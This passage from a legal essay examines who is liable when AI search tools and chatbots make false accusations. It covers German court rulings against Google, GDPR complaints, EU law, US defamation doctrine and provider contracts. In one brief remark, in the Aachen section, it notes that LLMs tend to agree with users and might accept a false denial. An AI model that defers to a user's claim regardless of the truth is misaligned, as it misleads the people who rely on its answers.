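The court accepted that users could check, but held that this doesn't excuse a false statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspapers. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is responsible for it even if the article inside contradicts it, because some people read only the front page. The overview also made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also noted that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page.

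Few people open the sources behind an AI summary, which supports the Munich court's reasoning. A visible warning would have given Google a better argument, and disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia. But a general notice wouldn't fully meet the court's objection to leaving readers to discover the truth for themselves.

### Rulings from before AI Overviews

Google also relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court held that a search engine doesn't have to check pages before listing them. It must act only when someone specifically notifies it of an obvious violation. The operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and can't investigate their claims. A general duty to check could also threaten search engines, and the internet would be practically unusable without them.

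LG München I found that neither argument works for an AI Overview. Google can compare the overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. People can also navigate the internet with links alone, so an overview may be convenient but isn't necessary. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence.

The older ruling, from 2013, concerned the searches that Google suggests as people type. The Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for these suggestions because its own software produces them, but required it to act only once it knew about a possible violation. The Munich court thought an overview goes well beyond a suggested search, since it gives an answer instead of proposing a question.

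Comparing every overview with its sources is harder than the judgment suggests, because automatic checkers make many mistakes. This difficulty would matter a good deal in a claim for damages, where the court would consider how careful the company was. It matters less for an order to stop, because a court can order even a careful company not to repeat a particular falsehood.

By the time of the hearing, Google's software had replaced the disputed text, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid. The court disagreed, because the algorithm could produce the old claims again and Google hadn't made a binding promise to pay a penalty if it did. This was a realistic concern, as Martin Bernklau found that false claims could return in Copilot.

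### What the publishers lost, and what is undecided

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The overview had linked the publishers to a debt collection agency, but the court didn't consider that damaging enough to make Google prove the link. The publishers therefore had to disprove it, and their affidavit didn't address it.

The publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found no such statement in either overview and held that readers might at most draw that conclusion themselves. This is difficult to follow, because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces as a picture, ends with a warning about a "known scheme" that sells subscriptions and collects debts in just that way. The court may have read the warning as describing the scheme rather than the publishers, but it doesn't explain.

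The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the patent and trademark firm Grünecker, suggests that this refusal may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. The same seems true for people named in records, because a company that receives a specific complaint would have to compare the answer with its sources and couldn't simply reply that the error wasn't obvious.

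The judgment is also only an interim injunction, which courts grant quickly, based on documents and affidavits, before any full trial. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google would appeal, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal in mid-June. No decision on the appeal appears to have been published by early December, and *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force.

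In Germany, appeals against interim injunctions end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on the Munich dispute only if the dispute went to full proceedings. The Federal Court may reach the underlying question sooner through a different case. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the higher regional court in Hamm held a company responsible for AI output under unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

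### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Berlin

Two courts had dealt with false AI answers before the Munich case. On September 10, 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court considered a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview on a medical subject. It accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, but dismissed the case because this overview was not false. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that the ruling lets companies use competition law against false AI texts. Competition law would be little help to a witness or a former assistant named in police files, who isn't competing with anyone.

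Thirteen days later, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order over a false statement by Grok on X. The chatbot had written that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the post to xAI, which had published it under the chatbot's own account. A post in a public feed looks more like a statement by the account's operator than an answer in a private chat does, so the Hamburg court had an easier question than the Munich court.

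Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a view more favourable to Google. A company that owns perfume brands had objected to AI answers that recommended cheaper "scent twins" and linked to shops that sold them. The court rejected the company's trademark and unfair competition claims. It noted that the software writes a new text for every query, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice. In its view, a reasonable user sees such a text as a summary of other websites, not as Google's own advertising.

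Grünecker considers this closer to how AI search works. Search engines have ranked and condensed other people's material for years, and it isn't obvious why condensing it into full sentences should make the operator the author. Google might also respond to strict liability by suppressing a lot of accurate information.

The two courts may disagree less than it seems. *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, points out that the Berlin texts largely matched the search results and linked every statement to one, while the Munich overview added claims that were not in the results. The Berlin court also had to decide whether Google was using a trademark to promote its own business, not whether it had made a false statement about someone. SKW Schwarz concludes that the further an answer moves beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to treat it as the provider's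 own. A company that wants a court to treat its records tool as the Berlin court treated Google's texts should therefore keep its answers close to the documents and link each sentence to a page that supports it, which are much the same measures that reduce hallucinations.

### A doctor and another man's conviction

In October 2026, German lawyers reported that the Aachen Regional Court had adopted the Munich court's reasoning in an order of September 24 (8 O 268/26) concerning a false accusation against an individual. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case.

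The man had been a senior physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June. On August 28 a colleague told him about the results of searching for his name with the German word for being released from one's duties. Google's AI Mode generated false claims that his employer had suspended him, that a court had convicted him of a crime, and that he had been involved in several employment lawsuits. The events concerned a different former professor.

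The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it wouldn't act. A formal warning from his lawyer on September 15 didn't help either. Nine days later he had a court order against three versions of the text.

Like the Munich court, the Aachen court held that AI Mode makes new statements and that Google can check them against its sources. It also relied on Google's refusal to act on an error it knew about. The judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else, which must have made the decision easier.

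The court added that Google could have checked by presenting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. This test is weak because LLMs tend to agree with users, so the AI might also accept a false denial from someone who had been convicted. Comparing the answer with the linked pages, as the Munich court proposed, would be more reliable.

The case closely resembles Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft. Battle's dispute went to private arbitration, whereas the doctor got a court order less than four weeks after he learned of the error. But the doctor got no compensation, and an order against three texts doesn't correct what people have already read.

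### The right to accurate data

The Munich publishers couldn't use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because it protects people, not companies. For an individual, the GDPR has several advantages over defamation law. It applies throughout the EU, complaining to a regulator is free, and information about an identifiable person counts as personal data even if it is false.

Personal data must be accurate, and the company responsible must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. People can ask what data a company holds about them, have errors corrected, and sometimes have data erased, for instance if the company processed it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. Anyone harmed by a violation can claim compensation, including for distress, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

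These rules are hard to apply to LLMs. A clerk can correct a wrong date in a customer database, but an LLM's false statement may not be stored anywhere as a sentence. It can arise from patterns spread over billions of numbers, or from a mistake the software makes while writing the answer. A company can filter the answer or retrain the model, but it can't look up the error and change it.

Whether data counts as accurate also depends on its purpose. A company could argue that its chatbot is meant to generate plausible text rather than supply facts, but that argument would be hard to defend if the company offers the tool as a way to find out what a set of police files contains.

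### The complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. But the answer also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, so someone who knew him slightly could easily have believed it.

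In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. The group argued that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule and that a small notice about possible mistakes didn't make up for this. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to impose a fine.

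OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint, and that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT it had since improved by adding web search. The newer version no longer called Holmen a murderer. This wasn't enough for noyb, because the false information might still be in the model, where neither Holmen nor anyone else outside OpenAI could check for it.

No decision on Holmen's complaint appears to have been published by early December 2026. An earlier noyb complaint suggests why such cases take so long. In 2024, noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could block answers about the person but couldn't correct the date. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU office, because the GDPR usually leaves cross-border cases to the regulator in that country. To avoid another transfer to Ireland,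 noyb directed Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company.

If the Norwegian authority decides Holmen's complaint, it could settle whether a company has to remove the cause of a false statement or only prevent users from seeing it. The German orders don't settle this, because a court can tell Google to stop displaying a claim without examining what is inside the model. Full removal may be technically impossible at present, and a reliable block would probably spare Holmen most of the harm. But a block on his name could also hide accurate information about other people called Holmen.

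### What the AI Act offers

The EU's AI Act mostly imposes safety and transparency duties on companies, which public authorities enforce. It gives people defamed by an AI no right to compensation or a correction, but they can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The Munich court noted that this complaint procedure doesn't replace existing legal remedies, so it decided the case under German civil law.

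The court did borrow the act's term "provider" to describe Google's role. Grünecker draws the opposite conclusion from the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, under which a provider isn't assumed to be the author of everything its model writes. But labelling rules are meant to let people know that a text came from an AI, and are little help in deciding who should answer to a person the text falsely accuses.

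The act may be more useful when officials rely on a false answer without publishing it. It classifies some AI systems used in policing, asylum and the courts as high-risk. Where those rules apply, someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. An asylum applicant in the EU could learn of a faulty summary this way. The applicants in the Home Office trial couldn't use this right, because the UK has left the EU.

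### Why product liability rarely covers reputation

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took care. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which would help claimants who can't see how an AI tool works.

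But only certain kinds of harm count: death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that wasn't used for professional purposes. Injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health. Harm to reputation isn't on the list. Applied to Robert Hale, the rules would work roughly like this:

| What the false answer leads to | Could Hale claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A recruiter rejects him | No. Financial loss alone isn't enough |
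| Friends avoid him and he is upset | No. Distress has to amount to a medically recognised condition |
| He develops depression that a doctor diagnoses | Possibly, if the court accepts that the answer shows a defect in the software |
| His publishing company loses customers | No. Only people can claim, not companies |

Even the claim for depression is uncertain. The directive treats software as a product, but its preamble states that information is not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided, under the previous directive, that printing dangerously wrong health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a false sentence is likewise just bad information. Hale could reply that he is complaining about the software that produced the sentence. No court appears to have decided which of them is right.

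In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win damages from a careless AI company. Courts could in some cases have presumed that the company's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Outside data protection law, someone seeking damages for a harmed reputation therefore still depends on national law.

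## When is the tool builder or the person who publishes liable?

Someone who publishes an AI tool's false accusation can be liable for it even if they didn't write it, and telling readers that it came from an AI is no defence. The law on tool builders is less developed. In 2024 a German court held a builder responsible for a false notice that its software produced from official announcements, but no US court appears to have ruled on a comparable tool.

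### Repeating a claim

*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes a hypothetical newspaper reporter who asks an AI tool about a college football player's life off the field. The tool answers that the player was arrested on suspicion of drunk driving and was credibly accused of cheating in high school. Both claims are true only of a different player with the same name, but the reporter prints them without checking.

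The player in the article can sue the reporter and the newspaper as well as the AI company. Under the repetition rule, which exists in both US and English law, anyone who repeats a defamatory claim is liable as if they had made it first. Adding "according to ChatGPT" doesn't help, because the court considers whether police actually arrested the player, even if the claim did come from ChatGPT. Without the rule, people could avoid liability for spreading a rumour by naming whoever started it.

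Liability depends on the impression the whole text gives, so a journalist can quote a false accusation in order to correct it. News reports on Mark Walters's lawsuit, for example, repeated what ChatGPT had written about him but explained that it was false.

Each repetition of a false claim is a separate publication. If a blogger copies the article and a podcaster reads the blog aloud, the player has a possible claim against each of them. The AI company may also be liable for these later versions, because US law can hold the first publisher responsible for repetition it should have expected. A company that markets its tool to newsrooms should expect reporters to print some of the answers. Lambert lists liability for repeated output among the questions the Walters ruling left open, since the journalist in that case didn't publish the output.

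### How much checking is enough?

In the United States, the person suing must also prove that the user who published the claim was at fault. If the person suing is a private individual, that usually means proving negligence. Courts commonly consider how damaging the claim was, how urgent the story was, how reliable the source seemed, and how easily the publisher could have checked it. A user who published an accusation of a crime from old records without opening the source document would struggle to show reasonable care on most of these factors. Such an accusation is very damaging, a file from 2005 is rarely urgent, and the document is often one click away.

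The user might compare the AI to a news agency, but the comparison seems weak. Many US courts let a newspaper reprint a reputable agency's story without checking it, unless something in the story should have raised doubts. The agency's reporters and editors have already worked on that story, whereas nobody reads a chat tool's answer before the user does, and the company behind the tool usually tells users to check.

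A public figure must prove actual malice, so the question is whether relying on software known to make mistakes is reckless. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to investigate isn't enough by itself. Knowing that LLMs hallucinate probably isn't enough either, because that is a general doubt about the tool, like knowing that newspapers and witnesses get things wrong.

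But the Court added that a publisher can't rely on its own claim of good faith if it had obvious reasons to doubt the source. One of its examples was a story based wholly on an unverified anonymous phone call. An AI accusation that cites no document is not much better. The case against a user who publishes one is stronger if the answer contradicted itself or the tool had replied that it couldn't open the file.

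In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court upheld a verdict against an Ohio newspaper that had accused a candidate for judge of offering favours to a witness. Nobody at the newspaper had interviewed a key witness or listened to a tape that could have helped settle whether the accusation was true. The Court distinguished deliberately avoiding the truth from failing to investigate. A user who never thinks of opening the link is therefore harder to hold liable than one who suspects that the document won't support the story and chooses not to open it. The person accused suffers the same harm in both cases, and the user's chat history may be the only evidence of what the user suspected.

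Lambert advises reporters to vet AI output as they would information from any other source, and to find out whether their newsroom has a policy on AI. Lambert also suggests they consider whether to tell readers about the use of AI. That is good practice, but disclosing the use of AI wouldn't make a false accusation any less defamatory.

### Accurate accounts of false records

The fair report privilege is an exception to the repetition rule. It protects a fair and accurate account of an official record even if the record is false. Otherwise a newspaper could hardly cover a trial, since at least one side's version is often wrong.

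To apply the privilege, a court compares the published account with the record, not with what really happened. The privilege therefore protects an accurate account even when the record is false, but doesn't protect an invented account of a true record. AI summaries are often partly accurate and partly invented. The table applies the court's comparison to the housekeeper's interview, in which OCR changed "Hall" to "Hale".

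| What the user publishes | How it compares with the interview | Would the privilege apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The housekeeper repeated an accusation against Hall, but hadn't seen the theft, and the owner later found the money | Accurate | Yes, if the interview counts as an official record |
| The housekeeper repeated an accusation against Hall | Accurate as far as it goes, but omits the correction | Probably not, because the account is unfair |
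| Hall took money from the safe | States hearsay as fact | No |
| The housekeeper repeated an accusation against Robert Hale | Names the wrong man | No |

The last version would accurately describe the faulty transcript, but the privilege wouldn't cover it, because the official record is the page itself, not the transcript a tool builder's software produced from it. The user wouldn't necessarily lose the case without the privilege, since Hale would still have to prove fault. The user could argue that trusting the transcript was an honest and reasonable mistake.

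Journalists made similar errors long before LLMs. In *Time v. Pape* (1971), *Time* magazine had described police brutality by an officer, based on a government commission's report, without saying that the report was only summarising the allegations in a complaint. Despite this attribution loss, the magazine won. The officer had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court held that *Time* had adopted one rational reading of an ambiguous document. A user who publishes an LLM's summary without opening the document would find it hard to use this argument, because they never interpreted the document themselves.

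Five years later, in *Time v. Firestone*, the Court considered *Time*'s report that a husband had won a divorce partly because of his wife's adultery. The divorce court had made no such finding. *Time* wanted constitutional protection for mistaken reports of court proceedings, and the Court refused. But it set aside the $100,000 award because no court had properly decided whether the magazine was at fault. Someone falsely accused in an AI summary of a judgment could likewise have to show both that the summary was wrong and that the user should have known.

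It is also unclear how much of the Epstein release counts as an official record. The privilege developed around court proceedings, public hearings and official reports, and its scope varies by state. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, treats an arrest as an official action that people can report, but doesn't extend the privilege to what police officers or witnesses say about the facts before the case reaches court. By that standard, a tip to the FBI would probably not qualify.

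A user who publishes a claim from the files could argue that describing their contents is reporting an official act, because Congress ordered the release and the Justice Department carried it out. No court appears to have settled the point. The argument is reasonable for a sentence such as "The files include an anonymous tip that accuses him", although the department didn't endorse the tip and warned that some documents might be fake. It is weaker still for a private email that is in the files only because investigators seized it. Users can reduce their risk by saying what kind of document it is, who made the claim, and whether anyone tested it.

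### England and Germany

English law is harder on publishers. The person suing must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, but doesn't have to prove that it was false or that the publisher was careless. A publisher who relies on truth as a defence has to prove it. Under the repetition rule, the publisher must prove that Hale took the money, not just that an AI or a housekeeper said so.

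A publisher can also argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. The court would then look at what the publisher did to check the claim, so this defence would be harder to make for someone who only copied a chatbot's answer.

England's reporting privileges cover fair and accurate reports of court proceedings and, subject to conditions, copies of and extracts from material that any government publishes. Quoting a released page is therefore safer than publishing an LLM's paraphrase of it.

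German courts ask whether someone has adopted a statement as their own. In the Campact case, LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had adopted Grok's false post by presenting it on the chatbot's account. The post cited only a television news programme and "Bundestag reports". The court saw no reason to think that readers discount a claim because an AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so the court expected users to give them particular weight. xAI had a chance to support the claim but submitted nothing.

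The order covers only xAI and its own chatbot. But a person who pastes an AI's answer into a post under their own name seems to adopt it at least as clearly, since they read it and chose to publish it.

### Passing on someone else's post

Americans who reshare a post have much better protection. Section 230 protects each "user" of an online service as well as the company that runs it. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied this to a woman who posted another person's article in online newsgroups. New Hampshire's Supreme Court reached the same result in 2022 for people who retweeted a defamatory post.

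Suppose someone posts a screenshot of the false answer about Robert Hale, and 5,000 people repost it. Hale may have a claim against the person who posted it first, but probably not against the 5,000, even though they did most of the damage. A reposter who adds "So he's a thief" is responsible for those words. The protection for reposters applies only online, so a newspaper that prints the screenshot can't use it.

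The person who first posted the screenshot could argue that they are protected if the AI company is legally responsible for creating the answer, because they then only passed on information that someone else provided. Hale could reply that the user helped create the text by asking the question, especially if the question assumed that Hale was at the villa. He could also argue that the company gave the answer privately to one person and never provided it for publication. No court appears to have ruled on this. A user who rewrites the answer in an article would have a much weaker claim to protection, because the words are then their own.

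### The tool builder

The LLM usually writes the whole false answer, but the tool builder's design choices affect what it writes. The most relevant ruling is from the Kiel Regional Court in Germany, which decided case 6 O 151/23 on February 29, 2024.

The defendant ran a business information portal. Its software extracted data from notices that must be published by law and used the data to answer searches. The portal falsely reported that a company had no assets, which a customer or bank could easily read as a sign of insolvency. According to Schulte Lawyers' *Legal monitoring Q4/2024* (2024), the court held the operator liable as a direct interferer. The Munich court later held Google liable on the same basis.

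The operator argued that it had played no part in the automatic process. The court replied that the operator had deliberately used wrongly programmed AI. This presumably means that the operator chose to use the software, not that it knew about the fault. The court also found that the operator presented the data as its own and had expressly accepted responsibility for the content.

This case is a closer match for a search tool for government records than the Munich case against Google. The source material was official, the operator was a specialised information service rather than a search engine, and no employee had written the false notice. The ruling didn't depend on how sophisticated the software was, so a builder couldn't avoid liability under it by using a simpler program than an LLM. But it is one regional court's decision, and it concerned a company's reputation.

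The Kiel operator used its own software, but most builders rent a model from a provider and could argue that the provider should be responsible for what the model writes. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected a similar argument in a later case, about a chatbot that had made false commercial claims on a medical practice's website. The court didn't accept that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct because a business can also act through automated systems.

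A consumer association brought the case under unfair competition law, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the decision was not yet final in June. The law firm MME (2026) thinks the principle could extend to data protection, and a company might then be responsible for the accuracy of what its chatbot generates about customers, job applicants or employees. The same reasoning could apply to what a records tool generates about a witness, though the decision may change on appeal.

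A Canadian tribunal had made a similar decision about Air Canada on February 14, 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could book at the regular price and claim a discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Kanzlei Dr. Bahr quotes the tribunal's holding that the airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. The tribunal based this duty on the airline's commercial relationship with the customer. Robert Hale has no such relationship with the builder of a tool he never used, so he would have to rely on defamation or data protection law.

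The Munich judgment partly supports holding builders responsible. Munich Regional Court I (2026) relied in part on Google's sole influence over the algorithms, whereas a builder that rents a model shares control with the provider, since it can change the prompt and the search but can't retrain the model. The court also refused Google the EU's exemption for companies that merely host other people's content, because Google's software had made new statements. A builder that only displays scanned pages could have a good claim to that exemption, but one that adds AI summaries probably couldn't claim it for the summaries.

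### How a US court might see the builder

An American plaintiff would have to prove that the builder was at fault. A builder that published thousands of ready-made profiles without reading them would have to defend that choice. With a chat tool, the plaintiff would have to show that the design was careless. In either case, a complaint that the builder had ignored would be useful evidence.

The prompt could also affect whether Section 230 protects the builder. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home, wasn't protected for allegedly discriminatory content because it had helped develop that content. The site had required users to answer questions about characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation, and used the answers to match people. A builder that tells an LLM to list each person's possible crimes, as Jmail's team did for its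 profiles, has arguably done something similar. A builder that used a neutral prompt could more easily argue that any false words came from another company's model.

A builder might also argue that a list of possible crimes is an opinion. US law gives considerable protection to an opinion based on facts the reader can see. If a profile accurately quotes an email and adds that the sender may have broken a particular law, the builder has a fair argument. If the LLM misread the email or attached it to the wrong person, the opinion is based on a false fact, and the words "may have" won't necessarily protect the builder.

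Being a volunteer doesn't give a builder a separate defence. It may affect how much checking a court considers reasonable, and it does affect whether the builder can pay damages.

### What the contracts say

Anyone who builds a tool on another company's model or signs up for a chatbot accepts the provider's terms. Providers revise these terms often, and the provisions described here were in force during 2025.

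OpenAI required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. It also prohibited using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on them, such as making employment or housing decisions. A recruiter who rejected Hale because of ChatGPT's answer would have broken that rule. Anthropic told consumers not to rely on output without independently confirming it. Its commercial terms also required tool builders to warn their users that factual claims might be false and needed checking.

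Google's generative AI policy prohibited automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as employment and law, unless a human supervised them. xAI's acceptable use policy also restricted high-stakes automated decisions about people. Terms that target automated decisions don't cover a person who reads a false answer and then rejects an applicant, because a human made that decision.

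The companies also limited what they would pay their own users. OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the last 12 months' payments. Anthropic's cap was the greater of $100 and six months' payments, and Google's was the greater of $200 and 12 months' payments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as a claim that output infringed a copyright. These indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and losses, didn't cover defamation. OpenAI's business terms also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they built.

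None of this binds Robert Hale, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a builder pays a provider $500 a month and Hale wins $300,000 from the builder over the false answer about the safe. If the contract caps the provider's liability at 12 months' fees, the builder can recover at most

12 × $500 = $6,000

or 2% of the award, and only if it can show that the provider broke the contract. Now suppose Hale sues the provider instead and wins the same amount. The provider has to pay him $300,000, but it may be able to reclaim the money from the builder under an indemnity. If the builder is a volunteer with $10,000, the provider bears most of the loss. The contract changes who ends up paying, but not what a court can award Hale.

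But if Hale has an account with the provider, its terms may require him to take his claim to arbitration, where Jeffery Battle's dispute with Microsoft went.

Terms can also be evidence of whether someone was at fault. In Georgia, OpenAI's warnings helped show that it had been careful. The same warnings could count against a user who agreed to check the output and then published it unchecked, or a builder that removed the warning or told its customers that the tool was accurate.

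### Who gets sued in practice

All four US defamation suits that Lambert reviewed in October 2025 were against AI companies. Suits against tool builders, or against users who publish an AI's false claim about a person, seem to be rare. An AI company has more money than a blogger or a volunteer, and a ruling against it could prevent the same error from reaching other users. A user who notices the mistake may never publish it. Some publishers correct the error quickly, which leaves less to sue over. When people rely on a false answer privately, outsiders may not know who they are.

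In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued both Microsoft and BNN Breaking, a news site that used AI to produce articles. Microsoft's portal MSN had carried a BNN story about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct with a photograph of Fanning, which falsely implied that he was the accused. Software can easily make this mistake when it pairs a text that names nobody with a picture of someone in the same profession. A plaintiff in such a case may want to sue the distributor as well as the publisher, because far more people visit a portal like MSN than a small news site.

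### An author who accepted responsibility

Steven Rosenbaum, an American filmmaker, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, on May 12, 2026. Five days later, *The New York Times* asked him about quotations that seemed false or misattributed. According to The Daily Beast's *Author Steven Rosenbaum Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI*, he admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and opened an investigation. He said he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing, but that this didn't excuse the errors. He took full responsibility for them and promised to correct future editions.

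Rosenbaum has said that he marked which information came from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher, but the false quotations still got into print. Fact-checkers may be in the habit of assuming that an author copied a quotation from a real source, and an LLM can invent one that sounds just like the person it is attributed to.

He later put more of the blame on the chatbots. That may fairly explain how the quotations came about, but it wouldn't help him much in court, because he and his publisher would be responsible for what they had printed. They could try to recover some of the cost from an AI company, subject to the terms he had accepted.

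The technology news site Ars Technica also published AI-fabricated quotations attributed to a real person. It withdrew the whole article, and its editor acknowledged that the site had broken its own rule against publishing unlabelled AI material. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site apologised to its readers and the man it had falsely quoted. A website can remove an article within hours, but correcting later editions of a book doesn't fix the copies people already own.

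A made-up quotation isn't always defamatory. The Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that knowingly changing someone's words doesn't amount to actual malice unless it materially changes their meaning. One philosopher quoted in Rosenbaum's book said the invented words didn't misrepresent his views, so he would have little basis for a defamation claim. Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose university, Northeastern, covered the affair in *Book Publishing's AI Panic Is Here*, said a quotation attributed to her did misrepresent her views on emotions. She would still have to show that it damaged her reputation and that Rosenbaum was at fault. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

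## How should responsibility be divided?

Under most theories of responsibility, someone who publishes a false accusation without checking it should answer for it. The theories differ mainly on false answers that stay private. Suppose a volunteer built the search tool in the Hale example on a rented model, and the tool gave a recruiter and a blogger the false answer that Robert Hale took money from a safe. The recruiter turned Hale down for a job because of that answer, and the blogger published it.

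### The user decides what to do with the answer

AI companies come close to making users responsible by telling them, in their terms, to check output before relying on it. Eugene Volokh makes a better case for holding users responsible in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, although he rejects it. An AI answer can be a useful first step in research, and companies may withhold good leads if every lead could bring a lawsuit. The law already protects some tentative accusations for this reason. Someone who suspects a neighbour of beating his children can tell the police without being sure, because investigating is the police's job.

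The theory works well for the blogger, who had the links and chose to publish, but badly for the recruiter. Volokh replies that many people will treat the answer as the last step of their research, especially when they have little at stake. A recruiter with 40 other applicants has no reason to spend an hour checking the answer about Hale. Where the law fully protects complaints to official bodies, it usually adds safeguards that Hale doesn't get, such as penalties for deliberate lies and a hearing at which the accused can respond.

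Hale also couldn't make the recruiter pay. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) points out that defamation law doesn't make people liable for believing a false answer and refusing to do business with its subject. If users alone were responsible, nobody would compensate him for the lost job. The problem would probably grow as the tools improved, because people check a source less when it is usually right.

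### The provider wrote the words

UK Human Rights Blog concludes that the AI company is liable for such an answer. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, also wants US courts to hold the companies accountable. The company's model generated the answer, and an improvement to that model benefits every tool built on it. The company can also afford to pay, unlike most volunteers.

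But the provider's model received a transcript with the wrong surname and only half of the interview, and the provider never saw the scanned page. If providers had to pay for every builder's mistakes, they could ban searches of police files or charge much more for them. Builders could then switch to a model they download and run themselves, as X users suggested after OpenAI's warning to the builder of the Epstein chatbot. The company that released such a model can't filter its answers. Full provider liability could therefore leave the companies best able to improve the riskiest tools with no control over them.

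Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, oppose both broad immunity and broad liability. They want the law to take account of how a system works and to reward specific safety measures. An older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets. It may have done so because he had written academic articles on the subject.

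The three researchers give separate analyses of tools that only quote documents and tools that write new text. This distinction is useful for records because quotation is much safer for the people named, and builders would have less reason to choose it if the law treated both designs alike.

### Volokh's duty to act after a complaint

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, argues that existing defamation law can already apply to AI companies. One part of his proposal is a duty to act on complaints, which he describes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. It would work like this:

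1. The person tells the company which statement is false and why, for example because a quotation doesn't appear in the article the software cites.
2. Someone at the company makes a basic check.
3. The company adds the false claim to a list, and software compares new answers with the list before users see them.
4. If the company ignores the complaint and its software keeps repeating the claim, the company is acting with knowledge of the falsehood or reckless disregard for it, which is actual malice.

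Volokh compares the company to a bookshop owner, who may not have read the books but is liable for continuing to sell one after learning that it contains a specific libel. The company would only have to take reasonable steps, and Volokh accepts that a filter would miss some rewordings of the libel and block some harmless mentions of the person.

He also suggests a limit. If the software accurately reports a credible source's allegation and the subject disputes it, he is inclined not to make the company investigate. With government records, this limit separates a complaint like "The page says Hall, not Hale", which takes a minute to check, from one like "The cook lied about Hall", which would require investigating an old theft. Without the limit, a powerful person could get accurate accounts of the files removed just by denying what they contain.

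The complaint would help most if it reached the tool builder, who can correct the surname in the transcript so that later answers draw on the right text, however users word their questions. A provider can only filter answers about Hale.

Hale, however, didn't know about the answer, so he couldn't have complained before the recruiter rejected him because of it. Volokh partly addresses this problem by also supporting negligence claims over careless design, which don't require an earlier complaint. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggests that companies could remove quotation marks if they can't verify quotations, or have the software recheck any accusation before showing it. ChatGPT had falsely told him that a law professor had been accused of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim when he asked for details. A recheck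 might have caught the error, though LLMs also withdraw true statements when users question them.

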